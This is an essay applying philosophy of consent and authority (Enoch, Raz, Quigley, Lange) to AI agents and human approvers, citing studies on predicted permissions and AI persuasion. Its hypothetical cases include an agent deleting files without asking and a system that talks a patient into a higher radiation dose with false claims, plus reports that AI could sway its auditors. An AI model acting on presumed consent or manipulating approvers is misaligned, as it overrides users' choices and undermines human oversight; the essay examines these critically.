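Suppose the file-deleting agent never asks. It wipes the 400 old files overnight, and when the user sees the list in the morning, she admits she would have clicked yes. Or suppose it does ask, and she clicks yes without looking, but would have done the same after reading every name. In either case, the company behind the agent may say that the agent did no harm. The company is appealing to hypothetical consent, which a person did not give but would have given under stated conditions. The North Carolina statute also relies on hypothetical consent, but that of a reasonable person rather than the actual patient.

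Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, begins with cases where it seems natural to appeal to hypothetical consent. An unconscious patient will die without a blood transfusion, and she would surely agree to one if she were awake. A man is about to step onto an unsafe bridge, and a bystander who doesn't speak his language grabs him. A citizen has never accepted the authority of the state, but would have if he had been rational. Enoch thinks hypothetical consent matters in some cases like these, but he first has to answer two objections.

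### A power that nobody used

Consent is a normative power, and a power has its usual effect only when someone uses it. So if the user never gave permission, it is hard to see how the permission she would have given could make the deletion permissible.

The best-known version of this objection comes from Ronald Dworkin. John Rawls had defended principles of justice by asking what people would agree to if they didn't know their own place in society. Dworkin replied that a hypothetical contract isn't a contract at all, not even a weak one. Enoch isn't sure this is fair to Rawls, but accepts that the point needs an answer.

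Approval given afterwards has the same weakness. *Genetic Engineering and the Consent of Future Persons* (Gunderson, 2008) uses Tziporah Kasachkoff's example of a thief who takes something whose owner later approves. Her later approval doesn't turn the theft into borrowing. Gunderson argues that a right would protect people very poorly if we had to wait to see whether they consented later, and that what looks like late consent is closer to forgiveness. An agent that offers an "undo" button after deleting something may do less damage than one that deletes it permanently, but a user who doesn't press the button has not authorized the deletion.

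### The Transitivity Argument

The other objection is that hypothetical consent does no work of its own. The unconscious patient would have agreed to the transfusion for certain reasons. She is afraid of dying, say, and wants to go on seeing the people she loves. Those reasons already seem enough to justify the transfusion, so it is unclear what her hypothetical consent adds. Judith Jarvis Thomson and others had argued along these lines, and Enoch sets the reasoning out in five steps, which he calls the Transitivity Argument. Applied to the patient, they are:

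1. The transfusion is permissible because she would have consented.
2. She would have consented because of her underlying reasons, such as her wish to live.
3. "Because" is transitive, so if A holds because of B, and B holds because of C, then A holds because of C.
4. The transfusion is therefore permissible because of her underlying reasons.
5. Her hypothetical consent therefore does no work in justifying the transfusion.

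Denying step 2, by saying that her hypothetical consent rests on nothing, would leave no reason to ask what she would say if she were awake rather than in some other imagined situation. We choose that situation because she could respond to her reasons in it. Denying step 3 is also hard to defend, though Enoch sees a possible equivocation on "because". If the patient would have agreed out of blind obedience to doctors, her obedience would cause her consent without justifying anything, so "because" would mean something different in step 2 than in step 1. He doesn't rely on this reply, since it fails in cases like that of the rational citizen, who has good reasons for consenting.

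One can also accept the conclusion and treat hypothetical consent as evidence of what is right. A Christian who asks what Jesus would do needn't think that an act is right *because* Jesus would do it. Tom Dougherty suggested to Enoch that hypothetical consent may play this role in some everyday cases, such as gently touching a sleeping passenger to wake him at the last stop. But Enoch thinks hypothetical consent is more than evidence in the patient's case.

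In his own reply, he accepts the first four steps and rejects the fifth. He compares consent to solubility. Several different physical structures can make a substance soluble in water. If a cell absorbs a substance, and would have done so whichever of those structures made it soluble, then solubility explains the absorption better than the particular structure does, even though solubility depends on that structure. The patient might likewise have agreed because she feared death, felt a duty to her family or wanted to finish a philosophy paper. If the transfusion is permissible whenever she would have agreed, whatever her reason, then her hypothetical consent explains something that no single reason does.

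This reply shows only that the Transitivity Argument doesn't rule out a moral role for hypothetical consent, and how well it works depends on the condition under which the person would consent. We may not care why the man at the bridge would have changed his plans if he had known the danger. But asking what a citizen would accept if he were rational already involves asking what good reasons he has, so his consent again seems to add nothing.

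This problem is worse for David Estlund's theory of normative consent, in *Democratic Authority* (2008). Estlund holds that a person can be under someone's authority despite refusing it, if it would be wrong to refuse. In his example, a flight attendant takes charge after a crash and tells a passenger to help the injured. The passenger can't escape her authority by refusing, because he ought to have accepted it. Gopal Sreenivasan objected that the reasons why the passenger ought to consent seem to justify her authority directly. Enoch agrees that Estlund's view is especially vulnerable to the Transitivity Argument, because its hypothetical condition is itself moral.

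The objection applies to a hospital that puts the bed rule into effect without its director's signature and says that any decent director would have signed. If the rule is so good that refusing it would be wrong, the hospital should defend it by explaining why it is good. Mentioning the director only adds the impression that a person looked at the rule.

### The anxious patient and the Christian Scientist

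Enoch asks why actual consent matters in order to decide when hypothetical consent can replace it. For example, we want water because it relieves thirst, and hypothetical water can't do that. If actual consent serves more than one purpose, hypothetical consent might serve only some of them.

Enoch compares two unconscious patients who need a transfusion and would have refused it if awake. One is a Christian Scientist, whose religion in this example forbids transfusions. The other is terrified of needles. Enoch thinks that doctors may treat the anxious patient. He is less sure whether they may treat the Christian Scientist, but he is confident that treating her is more problematic.

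What the patients would have said can't explain this difference, because both would have refused. Rationality doesn't explain it either, since we can suppose that a perfectly rational person would have neither the fear nor the faith. How the patients would feel afterwards doesn't help, since Enoch thinks the difference would remain even if the Christian Scientist were glad to be alive.

Enoch's explanation relies on Harry Frankfurt, who pointed out in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) that people have desires about their own desires. The anxious patient wants to avoid the needle, but he may also wish that he didn't want this, or at least that his fear wouldn't decide what he does. Treating him overrides a desire he would be glad to lose. The Christian Scientist wants to refuse the transfusion and also wants to be someone who refuses. Her refusal is part of how she sees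 herself, so Enoch describes treating her as an assault on her self.

A well-known difficulty for Frankfurt's theory is that if a desire is a person's own only when they endorse it through a higher-order desire, that higher-order desire seems to need endorsement too, and so on. Frankfurt later tried to stop this regress by appealing to a person's decisive commitment to a desire. Enoch sets the dispute aside because he needs only the weaker claim that a desire is deeper when the person's other attitudes support it.

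To test whether hypothetical consent matters in addition to deep commitments, Enoch imagines a weak-willed Christian Scientist who is as devout as the other but would beg for the transfusion if he were awake and facing death. His deep commitments count against treating him, but his hypothetical consent counts in favour. Enoch is unsure of the right answer, but he suspects that this case differs both from that of a believer who would have held firm and from that of someone with no objection, which would mean that commitments and hypothetical consent both count. That conclusion relies heavily on an intuition about an unusual case, but Enoch also says that he no longer much minds which of the two should prevail. Either way, it matters whether people treat the patient as he would, at some level, want.

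The user with 400 files may have attitudes of both kinds. She hesitates to delete old installers because she hates throwing anything away, a habit she is trying to break. She also wants to keep her grandmother's letters and would be ashamed not to. If an agent deletes the installers without asking, it overrides a reluctance she doesn't endorse, but deleting the letters goes against something she cares about deeply. Predicting only that she would say no to both deletions doesn't distinguish these cases.

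### Salt at the dinner table

Enoch sometimes asks for the salt at dinner, and his daughter withholds it because she worries about his health. If he insists and she still refuses, she violates his autonomy by denying him the final say over his own dinner, even though salt has nothing to do with his deep commitments.

He therefore distinguishes two concerns that people call autonomy. Nonalienation is living by one's deep commitments, and sovereignty is having the final say over matters that are one's own. Actual consent can matter for either reason or both. Hypothetical consent can sometimes satisfy the concern for nonalienation, because an act that a person would have accepted, for reasons she identifies with, doesn't conflict with those commitments. It can't satisfy the concern for sovereignty, because if the choice about salt is Enoch's, what he would have chosen under other conditions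 is irrelevant.

This explains why both sides of the dispute seemed right. Dworkin's remark fits cases where people care about who decides, while the unconscious patient's doctors care mostly about what she values. Enoch thinks sovereignty matters most in sex and politics. Once someone has said no to sex, no claim about what she would have wanted makes it permissible. A government that followed everyone's deepest commitments would still be a dictatorship if the people had no say in its decisions.

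Sovereignty leaves some room for interpreting a person's decisions. Enoch describes a composer who appears to have made a slip in a score. An editor who corrects it may be respecting her decision, but not if she insists that the note is right. Similarly, a user might tell her agent to delete the "2109" folder when the only similar folder is called "2019". The agent might reasonably guess that she meant "2019", but it may not keep to that guess after she says she meant something else.

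The case for hypothetical consent is strongest when the person can't be asked. Sovereignty matters less for the unconscious patient because she can't decide anything at the time. Most approvers are awake and at a screen, so a company that chose not to ask them can't rely on the patient's case. But if malicious software starts encrypting a user's disk while she is asleep, and the agent has ten seconds to disconnect it, her position is close to the patient's, and the agent should do what she would want.

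Sometimes a person would say yes and still mind not being asked. Japa Pallikkathayil gives the example of a colleague who would gladly lend you a book but would resent it if you took it without asking. Correctly predicting his answer doesn't make it all right to take the book, because he also cares that the decision is his. Many users probably feel this way about their photographs or their money.

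An approval that nobody gave can't serve as a certificate or an endorsement either, because nobody has checked or judged anything. At most, the director's known values are a reason to expect that she would endorse the rule.

### Acting on a predicted yes

Software can use hypothetical consent by predicting what a user would approve and acting on the prediction. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) built a prototype, described in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*. They argue that agents need many pieces of personal data, and that constantly asking permission would defeat the purpose of automation. They asked 205 people online to imagine training a personal assistant and to decide whether it could share data, such as a passport number, with tools such as a travel-booking service.

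Their system uses OpenAI's language model o3-mini, which reads a user's earlier decisions and some facts about her. It also uses collaborative filtering, which online shops use to recommend products based on what similar customers chose. The system predicted 85.1 percent of decisions correctly. By comparison, a program that always predicted yes would have been right 69.3 percent of the time, because 5,244 of the 7,563 decisions in the data were permissions. Without a user's earlier decisions, the system was right 66.9 percent of the time, slightly worse than always predicting yes.

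The problem grows as approval rates rise. For the coding-agent users who approved 97 percent of commands, a predictor that always predicts approval is right 97 percent of the time. Out of 1,000 commands, it gets all 970 approvals right and all 30 refusals wrong. A predictor that identifies 20 of the 30 refusals but wrongly flags 40 of the 970 approvals is right only 95 percent of the time, but it is far more useful. The agent could ask the user about the 60 flagged commands and would go against her wishes on only 10 of the others.

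The share of refusals that a system predicts as approvals is more informative than its overall accuracy. For Wu and colleagues' system, this share was 15.2 percent, or about 350 of the 2,319 refusals. Limiting the system to its most confident predictions raised its accuracy to 94.4 percent, but it could then decide only about a quarter of the requests. Wu and colleagues present the system as a proof of concept and expect that users may have to decide the remaining requests themselves.

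Participants could answer "always share" or "never share", or give a yes or no for now and ask to be consulted again next time. The system learned from, and was tested on, only the "always" and "never" answers, which averaged 33.8 and 10.7 percent of the total. This choice matters a great deal for sovereignty, because more than half of the answers asked the assistant to check again. Excluding them makes sense when the aim is to learn settled preferences, but the people who gave them had said they wanted the final say, which a correct prediction of their next answer would not give them.

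Even a perfect prediction of what a user will click can be a poor guide to what she would accept. In Anthropic's experiment with planted commands, testers approved 910 of the 1,053 dangerous ones. A program that predicted every click correctly would have approved the same 910. Wu and colleagues found a milder version of the problem. In their study, 97 percent of participants shared data that a task didn't need at least once, and people who wrongly believed that some data was necessary shared it 78 percent of the time. A model trained on their answers learns these mistakes as well as their values.

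On Enoch's argument, hypothetical consent serves nonalienation only under conditions that bring out the attitudes a person identifies with. For the user, that means something like reading the list, understanding it and having time to think, so the argument doesn't support relying on predictions of careless clicks. What she would accept under those conditions may be very different from what she would click at the end of a long afternoon. Predictions of what she would accept are also much harder to test, because her log contains only the clicks. A company could learn more by asking her to carefully review a sample of past decisions, with an explanation of what each one did, and comparing her considered answers with the system's predictions.

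But the better the imagined conditions, the less the prediction may have to do with the hospital director herself. If developers ask what she would sign if she were fully informed and perfectly fair, they will probably end up asking which rule is fairest. The Transitivity Argument then applies again, and the reference to the director becomes unnecessary. To avoid this, developers should keep her values as they are and correct only for ignorance, haste or inattention, much as a good proxy does when deciding for a patient.

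A user can avoid much of this difficulty by actually consenting to let the agent act on its predictions. She might tell it to delete an installer whenever it is confident she would agree, and to ask about everything else. She has then used her power to consent and accepted the risk that the agent will guess wrong about an installer. But her permission covers only installers, and it doesn't extend to letters even if the agent gets better at predicting what she would agree to.

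### When the system shapes the yes

The reverse problem arises when an approver does say yes, but only after the system has changed what she wants. Suppose the singing teacher at first wants to refuse the higher dose of radiation. She then spends an hour talking to the AI system that drafted the plan, which falsely tells her that singers of her age rarely get work and that she would soon have had to stop anyway. By the end, she believes that her voice no longer matters much to her, and she signs, knowing about the hoarseness and wanting the treatment.

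She has now consented, and she may endorse her new preference as wholeheartedly as the Christian Scientist endorses her faith. Enoch (2020), in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, argues that such endorsement isn't enough for autonomy. His main example is a woman who eats too little so that her husband and sons can have more than they need. She grew up in a society that expects this of women. She wants to do it and wants to want it. Her desire is fully her own by Frankfurt's test, but Enoch finds it implausible that a person becomes more autonomous as her oppression deepens.

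The content of a preference doesn't settle whether it is autonomous either. Another woman might make the same sacrifice purely out of love, in a society where nobody expected it. And someone could use unjust means to replace a person's bad preference with a good one, which would still not be her own. Enoch concludes that we need to look at how the preference came about. All preferences have outside causes, so an outside cause alone doesn't make a preference less autonomous, but injustice towards the person does if it shaped the preference in a certain way.

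Enoch's example of a musician resembles the singing teacher's case. A teenager who would have loved to compose discovers that she lacks the talent and comes to prefer philosophy. If she then lets you take her instruments, you haven't stolen them, even though she changed her preference to suit what was possible. But if someone lied to her about her prospects, her consent may lack its full force. He thinks this is true even if you weren't the one who lied, though you might then have no way of knowing that anything was wrong. By the same reasoning, a hospital that buys a persuasive consent system from another company can't assume that its patients' consent has its full force just because its own staff didn't lie.

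The phrase "in the right sort of way" is the least precise part of the account. Enoch imagines being kidnapped and locked for years in a room with a piano, which he comes to love playing. An unjust kidnapping caused this preference, but it still seems to be his own. He offers no general rule for separating such cases from the others. He says that autonomy comes in degrees, and that a preference is less autonomous when the injustice was more serious or played a larger part in causing it.

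A person can also make such a preference her own. Enoch tentatively suggests that she may need to understand how it arose and then endorse it. If the singing teacher learns that the system misled her, thinks about it for a week and still wants the higher dose, her second yes carries more moral weight than her first. So a hospital that discovers the false claims should tell her and ask again. The hospital would be wrong to cancel the treatment on its own initiative, because a defect in her preference doesn't give anyone else the right to decide for her.

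This account allows a good deal of persuasion. If the system had told her truthfully that many singers teach for decades after losing their upper range, and this had changed her mind, she would have had no complaint. The case is harder when a model produces a false claim that nobody intended. It may be odd to call this an injustice, although a company that knew the risk and did nothing could be at fault. Enoch allows that false beliefs can weaken consent for separate reasons, so he doesn't need to find a wrongdoer in every such case.

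### How far AI can move an approver

Experiments show that current AI systems can be very persuasive. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people in Britain rated their agreement with a policy before and after a text conversation, with a median length of 14 minutes, in which an AI system or a person tried to change their mind. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who helped choose the topics, had paid time for research and could win up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinions 8.3 points more on a 100-point scale than a chat about something unrelated did, and the AI systems moved them 4.6 points further than the debaters.

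The AI was still more persuasive than the debaters after they were coached against it, but it lost that advantage when it had to write as briefly and slowly as they did. Normally it answered almost at once and wrote 294 words at a time, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. Hackenburg and colleagues think its advantage comes from the amount of information it can provide, since it made about 37 checkable claims in a conversation without the limits and about 12 with them.

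Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and whether people thought a partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate. An approver who feels well informed after a long exchange with a system may therefore have no idea which of the system's claims to believe.

The AI was also better at persuading people to give money. In a separate experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a professional canvasser. Compared with an unrelated chat, the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence and the canvassers by about 7 pence.

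These people were paid survey participants talking to strangers about public policy or charity, not approving an AI's decisions. A doctor or claims reviewer may be harder to persuade on a subject she knows well, since the AI's advantage was somewhat smaller among people who knew more about the issue. Hackenburg and colleagues mention, but didn't test, the worry that AI systems could sway the people who audit them. Still, an approver who can question a system about its own proposal is in a similar position to their participants, particularly when the proposal is a value choice.

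When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This is reassuring about long-term opinions but less so about approvals, because a signature takes effect while the persuasion is fresh. The singing teacher could regain her old view of her voice long after the radiation had damaged it. The fading doesn't prove that the persuasion was improper, since people forget sound arguments too, but it does give some reason to ask again after a delay before making an irreversible decision. The study didn't measure opinions after a day or a week, so the right length of delay is unknown.

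Another possible safeguard is to limit the length of a system's case. But the AI limited in this way was still about as persuasive as a coached champion, and a limit could also keep out facts the approver needs. A hospital might instead give its director short written cases for and against the rule, and have someone else check the claims in both.

Persuasion also makes successful prediction harder to interpret. Suppose that in January the director thinks a day of waiting should count for three percentage points of survival, and she refuses a rule that sets it at two. She discusses rules with the system every week. By June she thinks two is right, and the system predicts all her signatures correctly. Its predictions would be equally accurate whether it had learned her values or changed them. A written record of her January view would show that her view had changed, and the conversations might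 show why.

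## Deferring to an AI that judges better

A claims reviewer compares her past decisions with those of her employer's AI system and finds that the system was right more often. From then on she signs whatever it proposes. She has plenty of time, nobody would punish her for refusing, and the system hasn't talked her into anything. But if it had proposed the opposite on any of today's claims, she would have signed that instead, so we can fairly ask whether she has approved these decisions or merely obeyed.

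In Faden and Beauchamp's account, patients who go along with a doctor's orders submit without authorizing anything. The reviewer also goes along, but she does so to make fewer mistakes, which looks like a good reason. Joseph Raz built a theory of authority on reasons of this kind.

### Raz's service conception

Raz, in *The Problem of Authority* (2006), asks how anyone could be justified in subjecting her will to someone else's. His answer is the "service conception", on which an authority earns its standing by helping people do what they already had reason to do. It is a theory of practical authority, a standing to give directives that people have reason to follow in place of their own judgement. Placani (2021), in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, illustrates it with the board of a yacht club, which bans inflatable water toys from the marina. Three theses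 make up the core of the theory:

- The dependence thesis: an authority should base its directives mainly on reasons that already apply to the people it directs. The board should weigh what matters to the members, such as safety and a well-run club.
- The normal justification thesis: the normal way to show that someone has authority over a person is to show that she will probably comply better with the reasons that apply to her anyway if she treats his directives as binding than if she tries to follow those reasons directly.
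- The pre-emption thesis: a directive replaces the reasons that the authority was supposed to weigh. It is not one more reason to add to the pile.

A member who brings an inflatable slide may still think the ban is silly, but on Raz's view she shouldn't act on that opinion, because the board has already considered the fun she would have. Raz compares this to a court's verdict, after which the parties can't reargue the case. The rule prevails because it excludes the competing reasons, however strong they are. It excludes only reasons within its scope, so if a child falls into the water, she may throw him the slide.

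Raz adds an independence condition, under which an authority has standing only on matters where reaching the right answer is more important than deciding for oneself. Most members of a yacht club don't need to decide the question of water toys themselves. But the singing teacher choosing between two doses of radiation may have good reason to decide for herself how much weight to give her voice, even if a system could predict better than she can which dose would leave her more content. The condition resembles Enoch's idea of sovereignty, except that Raz compares the value of deciding for oneself with the value of deciding well.

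On this account, authority varies by person and by subject. In Raz's example, drug laws may have no authority over an expert pharmacologist on which drugs are safe to take, although other laws bind her as much as they bind anyone else. By the same reasoning, a new reviewer could have strong reason to follow a claims system's guidance while a specialist has none, or a reviewer could have reason to trust the system on dental claims but not on rare cancers.

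### What a disagreement is worth

Suppose the reviewer and the system separately judge whether the patient's plan covers the treatment in each of 1,000 claims, and a careful audit later establishes the right answers. The system is right 95 percent of the time and the reviewer 80 percent. Assume also that their mistakes are independent, so she is no more likely to err on a claim the system gets wrong than on any other.

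| | Reviewer right | Reviewer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| System right | 760 claims | 190 claims |
| System wrong | 40 claims | 10 claims |

The reviewer and the system disagree on 230 claims, and the system is right on 190 of those, or about 83 percent. If the reviewer overrides it at every disagreement, accuracy drops from 95 to 80 percent. If she always defers, accuracy stays at 95 percent, but the company would have made the same decisions without her, so her signature is not a check on the system.

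Real mistakes are seldom independent, since a confusing file may mislead both a person and a program. But dropping the assumption of independence doesn't help the reviewer much. In the best case for her, she gets right every claim that the system gets wrong, and the system is still right in 200 of their 250 disagreements, or 80 percent. In the worst case, she also gets wrong every claim that the system gets wrong, and the system is right in all 150 of their disagreements.

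Her opinion is still worth having. When she and the system agree, they are right on 760 of 770 claims, or nearly 99 percent, and the 230 disagreements contain 40 of the system's 50 mistakes. The employer could send those 230 to a specialist, who would improve the results if he got more than 83 percent of them right. This works only if the reviewer records her own answer before she sees the system's. If she starts copying the system, the disagreements disappear and the employer loses the best clue to where the mistakes are. So a weaker judge may be more useful giving an independent second opinion than holding a veto she ought not to use.

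A reviewer could compromise by giving the system's view extra weight without giving up her own. In *The Morality of Freedom*, Raz rejects a similar compromise, which treats an authority's reasons as 20 percent stronger than they look. He argues that when a person still contradicts the authority after this adjustment, she remains more likely than it is to be mistaken. His argument depends heavily on the assumption that she has no other relevant information.

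### Knowing when to overrule

Overriding the system improves accuracy only if the reviewer is right in more than half of the disagreements where she does it. She is right in only 40 of the 230 disagreements, about 17 percent, so she needs some sign of when she is likely to be right. Suppose she overrides the system whenever she has a strong hunch, and she has one in half of the 40 disagreements where she is right and in a fifth of the 190 where she is wrong. She then overrides the system 58 times, correcting 20 mistakes and introducing 38. Accuracy falls to 93.2 percent, even though her strong hunches are two and a half times as common when she is right as when she is wrong. Because she is wrong 4.75 times as often as she is right, a sign has to be more than 4.75 times as common when she is right for acting on it to improve accuracy.

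Information that the system lacked can easily meet that standard. Suppose some files contain a scanned letter from the patient's doctor that the system couldn't read, and she overrides the system only when such a letter contradicts it. If she does so in 30 of the 40 disagreements where she is right and 10 of the 190 where she is wrong, accuracy rises to 97 percent. It would reach 99 percent if she always knew whether she or the system was right.

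Quigley (2023), in *Against Deference to Authority*, calls this kind of advantage "accidental expertise". A person has it when she happens to know something relevant to one application of a rule, though she is no expert on the subject. In his example, a government sensibly restricts travel between districts during a pandemic, and someone has a sick relative a few streets away, just across a district boundary, who can't get proper care. She has no special knowledge of epidemics, but she knows that the boundary had to run somewhere and that whatever reason the officials had for placing it there had little to do with her relative.

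Raz can exempt the pharmacologist because her expertise covers a subject that she can identify in advance. Accidental expertise turns up case by case. To find out whether she has any, a person must think about the case in front of her, which a pre-emptive directive was supposed to make unnecessary. Raz does allow people to disobey when an authority's mistake is so clear that they can see it without deliberating. Quigley replies that many serious mistakes fall between obvious and hidden. They are "suspicious", meaning that enough is wrong to make a sensible person stop and look further. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, for instance, the American public health agency advised the general public against masks while wanting to keep them for medical staff. People with no medical training could see that the two positions didn't fit together well. Similarly, a reviewer who sees a system give different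 answers to two identical claims can become suspicious without knowing any statistics.

Quigley's alternative is a habit of obedience that circumstances can interrupt. He borrows the philosopher Philip Pettit's image of a cowboy who rides beside his cattle without steering them and takes control only if something spooks the herd. Similarly, a commuter drives her usual route without deliberating until she hears of roadworks. Once something interrupts the habit, the person weighs every reason she can find. She may still decide to obey the authority. Quigley suggests that she might disobey only if she is, say, 75 percent confident that the authority is wrong, to allow for her own bias.

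This suits the claims reviewer better than strict pre-emption, because she can sign routine cases quickly and still act on the doctor's letter. Its weakness is that it depends on something odd interrupting her habit. Anthropic's paid testers were presumably in the habit of approving commands, and even a plainly dangerous one seldom made them stop. Quigley accepts that a habit can become too entrenched. In repetitive work, it is probably better to have the software mark claims with a document it couldn't read than to rely on the approver to notice that something is odd.

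### Replacing her reasons or adding to them

Lange (2025) takes up the same dispute for beliefs in *Epistemic Deference to AI*. He argues that some AI systems may count as "artificial epistemic authorities" because they are much better placed than their users to reach the truth about some subject and can help those users reach it. He uses "AI preemptionism" for the view that a user should let such a system's output replace her own reasons for or against a conclusion. The argument for this view is that if the system has a better track record than she does, mixing in her own opinion can only make the result worse.

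Lange rejects this view and thinks three familiar objections to deferring to human experts are stronger when applied to AI. First, an expert may lack information that the layperson has, and a system's impressive record encourages users to assume that it has already taken their information into account. Second, deference can trap people in a community that trusts the wrong sources, and software that chooses what its users see may do this without their noticing. Third, a person who gives up her own reasons needs new ones, but many systems supply only an answer. A doctor who defers to such a system's diagnosis no longer has any grounds of her own for it.

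Lange's claim that AI systems show no hesitation or self-doubt is already outdated, since newer models sometimes express uncertainty in their written reasoning. But his worry about uncritical deference still holds, judging by the hiring experiment of Chen and colleagues.

Lange prefers a "total evidence" view, on which the user treats the system's output as one weighty reason among others. She defers by default, but withholds or reconsiders her deference in four situations: the question falls outside the area in which people have validated the system, there is evidence of bias or repeated errors, a comparably reliable person or system disagrees, or she has reasons of her own that the system plausibly didn't consider. Lange thinks this gives human oversight a purpose apart from taking the blame, because somebody has to watch for these situations. It should also slow the loss of skill among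 experts who would otherwise just pass answers along.

The two views differ less in practice than their labels suggest. A reviewer who knows the figures of 95 and 80 percent and properly weighs all her evidence will side with the system in every bare disagreement, just as a preemptionist would. The views differ over the doctor's letter, where Lange's is clearly better because it allows the 30 corrections that strict pre-emption would forbid. But it doesn't permit the reviewer to override the system just because she feels strongly. A company that trains its staff to "use their own judgement" without saying when would probably get the 93.2 percent.

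### Being right and having a right to direct

Even if the reviewer should nearly always follow the system, that may not give it authority over her. Kenneth Himma objects that being cleverer than someone doesn't entitle you to give her orders. His *Just 'Cause You're Smarter than Me* (2007) argues that the normal justification thesis fails both as a reason for an individual to accept someone as a pre-emptive authority and as an account of when a state is legitimate.

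Stephen Darwall develops the point with an example about retirement savings. Suppose a man would save more sensibly if he did whatever a financial expert told him, and he has no good reason to decide for himself. Under the normal justification thesis, the expert seems to have authority over him. Yet she has no right to his obedience, and if he ignores her, he may be foolish but he doesn't wrong her. Darwall thinks that real authority includes a standing to hold people accountable. If you step on someone's foot, she has that standing when she tells you to move, and it doesn't come from knowing more than you do.

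McBride (2011), in *Darwall Versus Raz on Practical Authority*, reconstructs Raz's answer. Raz agrees that the expert has no practical authority. She has epistemic authority, meaning her opinion gives the man reason to believe something, in this case that a certain fund is the best one. Once he believes it, she no longer knows better than he does what he should do, so the normal justification thesis doesn't apply. Raz says that practical authority has a role in other cases, such as when people need to coordinate or when someone has to draw a line that could reasonably go in several places. For example, drivers need a rule about which side of the road to use, and expert opinion about roads can't supply one.

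Others would give the expert more authority. Star and Delmas (2011), in *Three Conceptions of Practical Authority*, discuss Darwall's case of an alarm clock whose recorded voice orders its owner out of bed. Darwall denies that the clock has authority, because it has no standing to hold anyone to account. Star and Delmas reply that a personal coach who gave the same order could have authority over a client who hired him to improve her discipline, even if nobody would blame her morally for staying in bed, and they are willing to say the same of the clock. They also consider a stranger who has secretly gathered very accurate information about you and tells you to do something life-changing. Most people would deny that he has authority, but Raz can explain this without Darwall's theory, because you have no well-founded trust in a stranger. An AI agent that has read a user's mail for a year could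 resemble the coach or the stranger, depending on whether she asked it to and what she knows about its record.

Raz's concession matters more for approvals than who wins the argument. The claims system's record gives the reviewer a reason to believe that a claim is covered. If she also has a duty to sign, she owes it to her employer, who may have told her to follow the system. Quigley quotes R. P. Wolff's definition of obedience as doing what someone tells you *because* he tells you to. By that definition, a reviewer who signs because the record shows that the system is probably right isn't obeying it, just as a cook who relies on a thermometer isn't obeying the thermometer. A reviewer who signs because the screen shows "approve" and the company expects a yes is obeying. Both reviewers behave the same way while the system is accurate. If its accuracy fell to 60 percent and they knew it, the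 first would stop deferring, while the second would continue until somebody told her to stop.

### Whether she can know that it judges better

Raz requires that people be able to know that an authority meets his conditions, since otherwise they would follow the right authorities only by luck. Placani doubts that they can know this. One of her arguments distinguishes believing something from accepting it, which means acting on the assumption that it is true. You may believe that a tall ladder is stable but not accept it until you have checked, because a fall would do so much harm. Placani argues that Raz's normal justification thesis gives people a reason to act as if an authority were legitimate, but not a reason to believe that it is.

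The distinction between believing an answer and acting as if it were true is useful for approvals, even if, as a defender of Raz could say, acting as if is all that anyone needs from an authority. The reviewer can accept all 1,000 of the system's answers for the purposes of her job while believing, correctly, that about 50 of them are wrong. If the log then records that she judged each claim to be covered, it records 1,000 beliefs that she doesn't hold with any confidence.

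The problem is worse if the record may be false. Placani draws on Ulrike Heuer's point that a false belief can explain an action, and sometimes excuse it, but can't justify it. If the vendor invented the 95 percent figure, the reviewer's trust explains why she signed, and she may be blameless if she had no means of checking, but her trust doesn't make the wrong decisions any better.

Placani's other two objections concern what the subject is supposed to compare. Raz concedes that the value of deciding well and the value of deciding for oneself are sometimes incommensurable, meaning that neither outweighs the other and they aren't equal. In such cases there may be no answer to whether a person is under an authority. Raz also never fully explains the "right reason" that an authority is meant to help people follow. To test whether following an authority has helped her conform better to right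 reason, a person needs some idea of what right reason required, and people with different values and traditions will disagree about that. This objection has little force for insurance claims, because an audit supplies the answers, but it may be decisive for value choices.

### When nobody has the answers

The hospital director can't draw up a table like the reviewer's for the bed rule. She can count how often she and the system disagree about how much a day of waiting should matter, but she can't tell which of them was right each time, because there is no audit like the one the 83 percent figure depended on.

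A vendor might still advertise that its system answers 95 percent of ethical questions about intensive care correctly. The vendor most likely got that figure by comparing the system's answers with the votes of a panel of doctors and ethicists, in which case it measures how well the system predicts the panel. If the director has grounds for trusting the panel's values more than her own, the system is useful to her as a quick way of guessing what the panel would say. But she would need some record of the panel being right, and establishing that raises the same problem as establishing that the system is right.

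The authority of a value choice may not depend only on whether it is correct. Rondel (2012) argues in *Raz on Authority and Democracy* that the soundness of the outcomes can't fully explain why democratic decisions bind people. If he is right, a weight on waiting time that a legitimate body voted for might bind the director in a way that an equally good weight chosen by an AI would not.

Sarah McGrath gave the wider problem its usual name in *The Puzzle of Pure Moral Deference* (2009). Pure moral deference means accepting a moral view on someone else's word when that person has no advantage in the non-moral facts. Most people are comfortable relying on a stranger for directions but find it odd to settle a moral question that way, as Eleanor did when she took her friend's word about eating meat. McGrath has also argued that we lack independent ways of checking who is good at moral judgement.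 We can check a forecast of rain against the next day's weather, but we can mostly only check moral advice against our own opinions. Hills's objection that Eleanor still doesn't understand the reasons for her view applies even if the adviser is reliable.

Defenders of moral deference start from cases where refusing to defer looks worse. In *Second-Hand Moral Knowledge* (1999), Karen Jones describes a man in a shared house who often fails to see sexism that his housemates notice. He learns to take their word for it, and it is hard to see what he would gain by waiting until he could notice it himself. In *A Defense of Moral Deference* (2014), Enoch imagines a friend whose judgement about wars has proved better than his. Enoch tends to support a war at first and later conclude that it was unjust, as his friend had thought all along. Enoch thinks he should defer to his friend about the next war,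 because insisting on working out his own view would increase the risk that he supports the killing of innocent people.

Enoch's example also partly answers McGrath, because it shows how a person can build up a moral track record without an answer key, by using his own later judgement once he has calmed down and learned more. The director could do something similar by writing down her view and the system's view of each proposed rule, then returning to both a year later, after talking to patients, families and staff. If she had come to agree with the system in 16 of 20 disagreements, she would have some reason to take its view more seriously than her own first impression.

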